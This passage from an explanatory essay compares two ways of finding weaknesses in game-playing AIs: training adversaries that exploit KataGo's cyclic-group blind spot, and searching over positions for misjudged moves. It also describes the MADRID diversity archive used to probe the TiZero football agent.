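Adversaries tend to settle on a single flaw, as the example predicts. Wu expects any particular adversary to find one or two of the many kinds of cyclic fight, somewhat arbitrarily, and then keep using them. The kinds differ in the size of the loop, whether it contains an eye, whether the stones inside are alive or dead, and how many liberties each group has.

Wang and colleagues' adversary changed its method during training. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's network, which played without search, by luring it into building a large group with few liberties. The adversary left many single stones around the group, any of which KataGo could have captured on the next move. Most of these groups were not loops, but by 270 million steps the adversary was mostly using loops, which eventually worked against deep searches as well.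 Someone who studied only the finished adversary's games would see little of the earlier weakness.

In another run, the adversary started from an early KataGo network and found a different flaw. It set up a seki, in which neither player should move. A repair for the earlier flaw barred KataGo from passing, so it had to play there and lose its stones. This adversary lost when KataGo was allowed to pass, so the repair had created the new flaw.

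An adversary can also get worse at exploiting a flaw that is still there. After Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary to beat newer KataGo networks, its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%, although that network had not changed.

The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the adversary finds the best flaw available. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of repeated training, and three of the adversaries did rather poorly against the KataGo version they had trained to beat. The last adversary beat every version, including the three that those adversaries had struggled against. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these three versions were no more robust than the final one and that the three adversaries had got stuck during training. An adversary's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the engine is sound.

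### Errors in games the adversary loses

A win rate also leaves out mistakes that the adversary fails to punish. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team examined ten games that their adversary had lost. In every one, KataGo had built a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected to another group. Those moves may not have been a response to the danger, because they also made sense as ordinary play for a player far ahead.

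An early, much weaker KataGo network shows the same ambiguity. Partway through training, the adversary began to beat this network less often. The expert did not think the network judged the positions any better. It seemed to play more defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo did better with more visits on positions from lost games, where the loop was already on the board. This partly answers a similar doubt they raise about deeper search, that it might make KataGo lose less often only because KataGo builds fewer loops. Their tests show that this is not the whole explanation.

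Position tests can also give early warning about engines that nobody has trained an adversary against. Training an adversary with Wang and colleagues' method requires running the target's network on huge numbers of positions, while a position test needs only the engine's answer. In a comment on the 2023 forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wang's team pointed to a video in which the Chinese engines Golaxy and FineArt misjudge cyclic positions. They cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean anyone could beat these engines from the opening, but people later beat FineArt with cyclic groups.

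### Cost and the need for an examiner

Searching for positions usually takes much less computation than training an adversary when the target does little or no search. To look for wrong moves by KataGo's network, Lan and colleagues' program used about 660,000 network evaluations per recorded game, about four-fifths of them for the examiner. A single game against KataGo at 4,096 visits takes about as many if KataGo makes 150 moves. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary played about a million training games, though many were against KataGo with far less search. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Training the adversary that exploited passing took only about 20 days on the same measure.

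When the target searches deeply, the advantage shifts to the trained opponent. At 50 visits per position, Lan and colleagues' program tried about 90,000 altered positions per game, as many engine moves as in 600 full games. Repeating this at ten million visits per position would take far too much computation, whereas Wang and colleagues played just 50 games at that setting. The method their adversary had learned against at most 131,072 visits still worked. A position search could similarly save computation by finding mistakes with a shallow search and retesting only those with a deep one.

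A trained adversary needs no examiner because the game's result shows who won, but the result doesn't identify the losing move. To find where KataGo went wrong, Wang and colleagues' expert had to work back through each game to the last position from which KataGo could still have won. A position search identifies the exact move, but an examiner has to establish that the move is bad. If the examiner shares the engine's error, the search finds nothing.

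### Patterns that take many moves to build

A shared error would have kept Lan and colleagues' program from finding the cyclic weakness, no matter how fast it ran. Their search also stays within two stones of a recorded game, while the simplified ring in the earlier diagram involves 44 stones. Allowing four added stones instead of two would raise the number of altered positions per game from about 600,000 to roughly 300 million, and four stones would still be too few to build a ring.

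Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large, vulnerable loop. If so, there was less than a one-in-ten chance that any of the 99 recorded games Lan and colleagues used contained one.

The program would probably have discarded the position anyway. KataGo still makes this error with far more than 800 visits, so the examiner would usually have rated the ring as safe, just as the target did. If the examiner had detected the danger, the program would have skipped the position because the target was already wrong before any stones were added.

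The adversary found the pattern on its own. Wang and colleagues say they learned of the weakness only after training, when KataGo had been in wide use for several years. This is the strongest argument for training adversaries. A position search covers only the changes its designers thought to include, and nobody was deliberately building large loops. An adversary can discover a plan that takes a hundred moves if the plan succeeds often enough during training for the adversary to learn from it.

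### Using the two methods together

Wang and colleagues' project grew partly out of a Go position that one of the team had built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can always connect them. If White plays between two columns, Black joins those two, and otherwise Black joins any pair. Once all the columns are connected, Black captures a large white group and wins. A person can follow this plan easily, but when KataGo played against itself from this position, it lost 40% of the time as Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black must answer every threat correctly over a long series of moves. The position looks nothing like one from a real game, so an adversary starting from the opening would have almost no chance of reaching it.

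Lan and colleagues suggest using the positions found by search to train an adversary. It could begin its training games a few moves before a position that KataGo misplays, learn to reach that position, and then start from earlier and earlier moves. Zahavy and colleagues did something similar when they started AlphaZero partway through the solutions of chess puzzles. If the adversary learned to reach the position from the opening, that would prove the flaw was exploitable. If it failed, the flaw might be like C, or the training might have got stuck.

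Tseng and colleagues varied the starting network instead. Hoping to find different attacks, they trained two adversaries starting from an early version of the cyclic adversary that did not yet use loops. The one trained against the December 2023 KataGo network found the gift position, while the one trained against the network from the nine rounds of repeated training found another cyclic attack. So a different starting point may help, but it doesn't guarantee finding a different flaw.

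Researchers have also edited positions that an adversary reached, as Wu did to break the loops. Such edits serve as a consistency check, because the engine's evaluation should stay the same when a stone that doesn't affect the fight is changed. A program could make these edits automatically, starting from positions known to arise in play, and could also vary the size of the ring or the number of liberties. A person or a short search near the capture could then confirm the result, which would partly solve the problem of an examiner that shares the engine's blind spot.

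### An archive of different failures

Neither a trained opponent nor a search over positions ensures variety. The opponent keeps using what works, and a search that ranks positions only by the size of the error can return many near-identical ones. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in simulated football. Its method, MADRID, keeps an archive with a separate place for each kind of situation, so a severe failure in one kind can't displace the failures found in others.

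The target was TiZero, a program that controls ten players and had trained for 45 days. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and classifies situations by where the ball is. It also uses 51 reference players, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. The archive has a place for every combination, or 8,160 in all. The method works as follows:

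1. It places the players and the ball at random and stores some of these arrangements.
2. It picks a stored arrangement with its reference player, then moves the footballers and the ball slightly.
3. From the new arrangement, the reference player and TiZero each play a short game against TiZero. The side being measured gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal.
4. It calculates how much better the reference player did, averaged over four repetitions.
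5. It stores the arrangement if its place is empty or if the difference is larger than for the one already there.

If V(X, Y) is X's average result against Y, the difference for reference player R and target T is

$$V(R, T) - V(T, T)$$

Samvelyan and colleagues call this an estimate of regret, which here shows that another player did better from the same starting point. That player doesn't have to be stronger overall, and in about 90% of the arrangements MADRID found, a nominally weaker player outperformed TiZero. Tsai and colleagues used a different measure, which compares an engine's estimates with the result of its own game.

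TiZero failed in various ways. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to stop an opponent who ran slowly with the ball. On random arrangements, the reference players did slightly worse than TiZero on average, so the search was finding unusual weaknesses. But random placements of footballers, like random chess boards, may be unrealistic, and the experiments don't show how often the arrangements occur in full matches. Some of the largest differences may also be luck, because the football simulation is random and each estimate uses only four repetitions.

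In Go, an archive could sort positions by the size of the threatened group, whether it forms a loop, and how many moves remain before its capture. Older networks could serve as reference players. Such an archive would keep cases like the ladder position sunshower found, where an older KataGo network handled a line that a newer one misread.

Older networks would not help find an error that they all share, but a trained adversary could. Suppose White can surround and capture a black ring. When KataGo plays both sides, White misses the chance and loses, so White's result is −1. If the cyclic adversary plays White from the same position and wins, its result is 1. The difference is 2, the largest possible, even though no ordinary engine judges the position correctly.

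Parts of such a system already exist. KataGo's collection of cyclic training positions includes many variations, but people chose them. In chess, Feng and colleagues' generator earns a reward only for puzzles that differ enough from earlier ones. But it selects puzzles whose solutions Stockfish finds late in its search, so it would miss errors that persist at every depth it tests. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the football work, describes MADRID as adaptable to other domains. In a board game, switching off each engine's random choices would make every replay from the same position give the same result, so luck would no longer inflate the differences.
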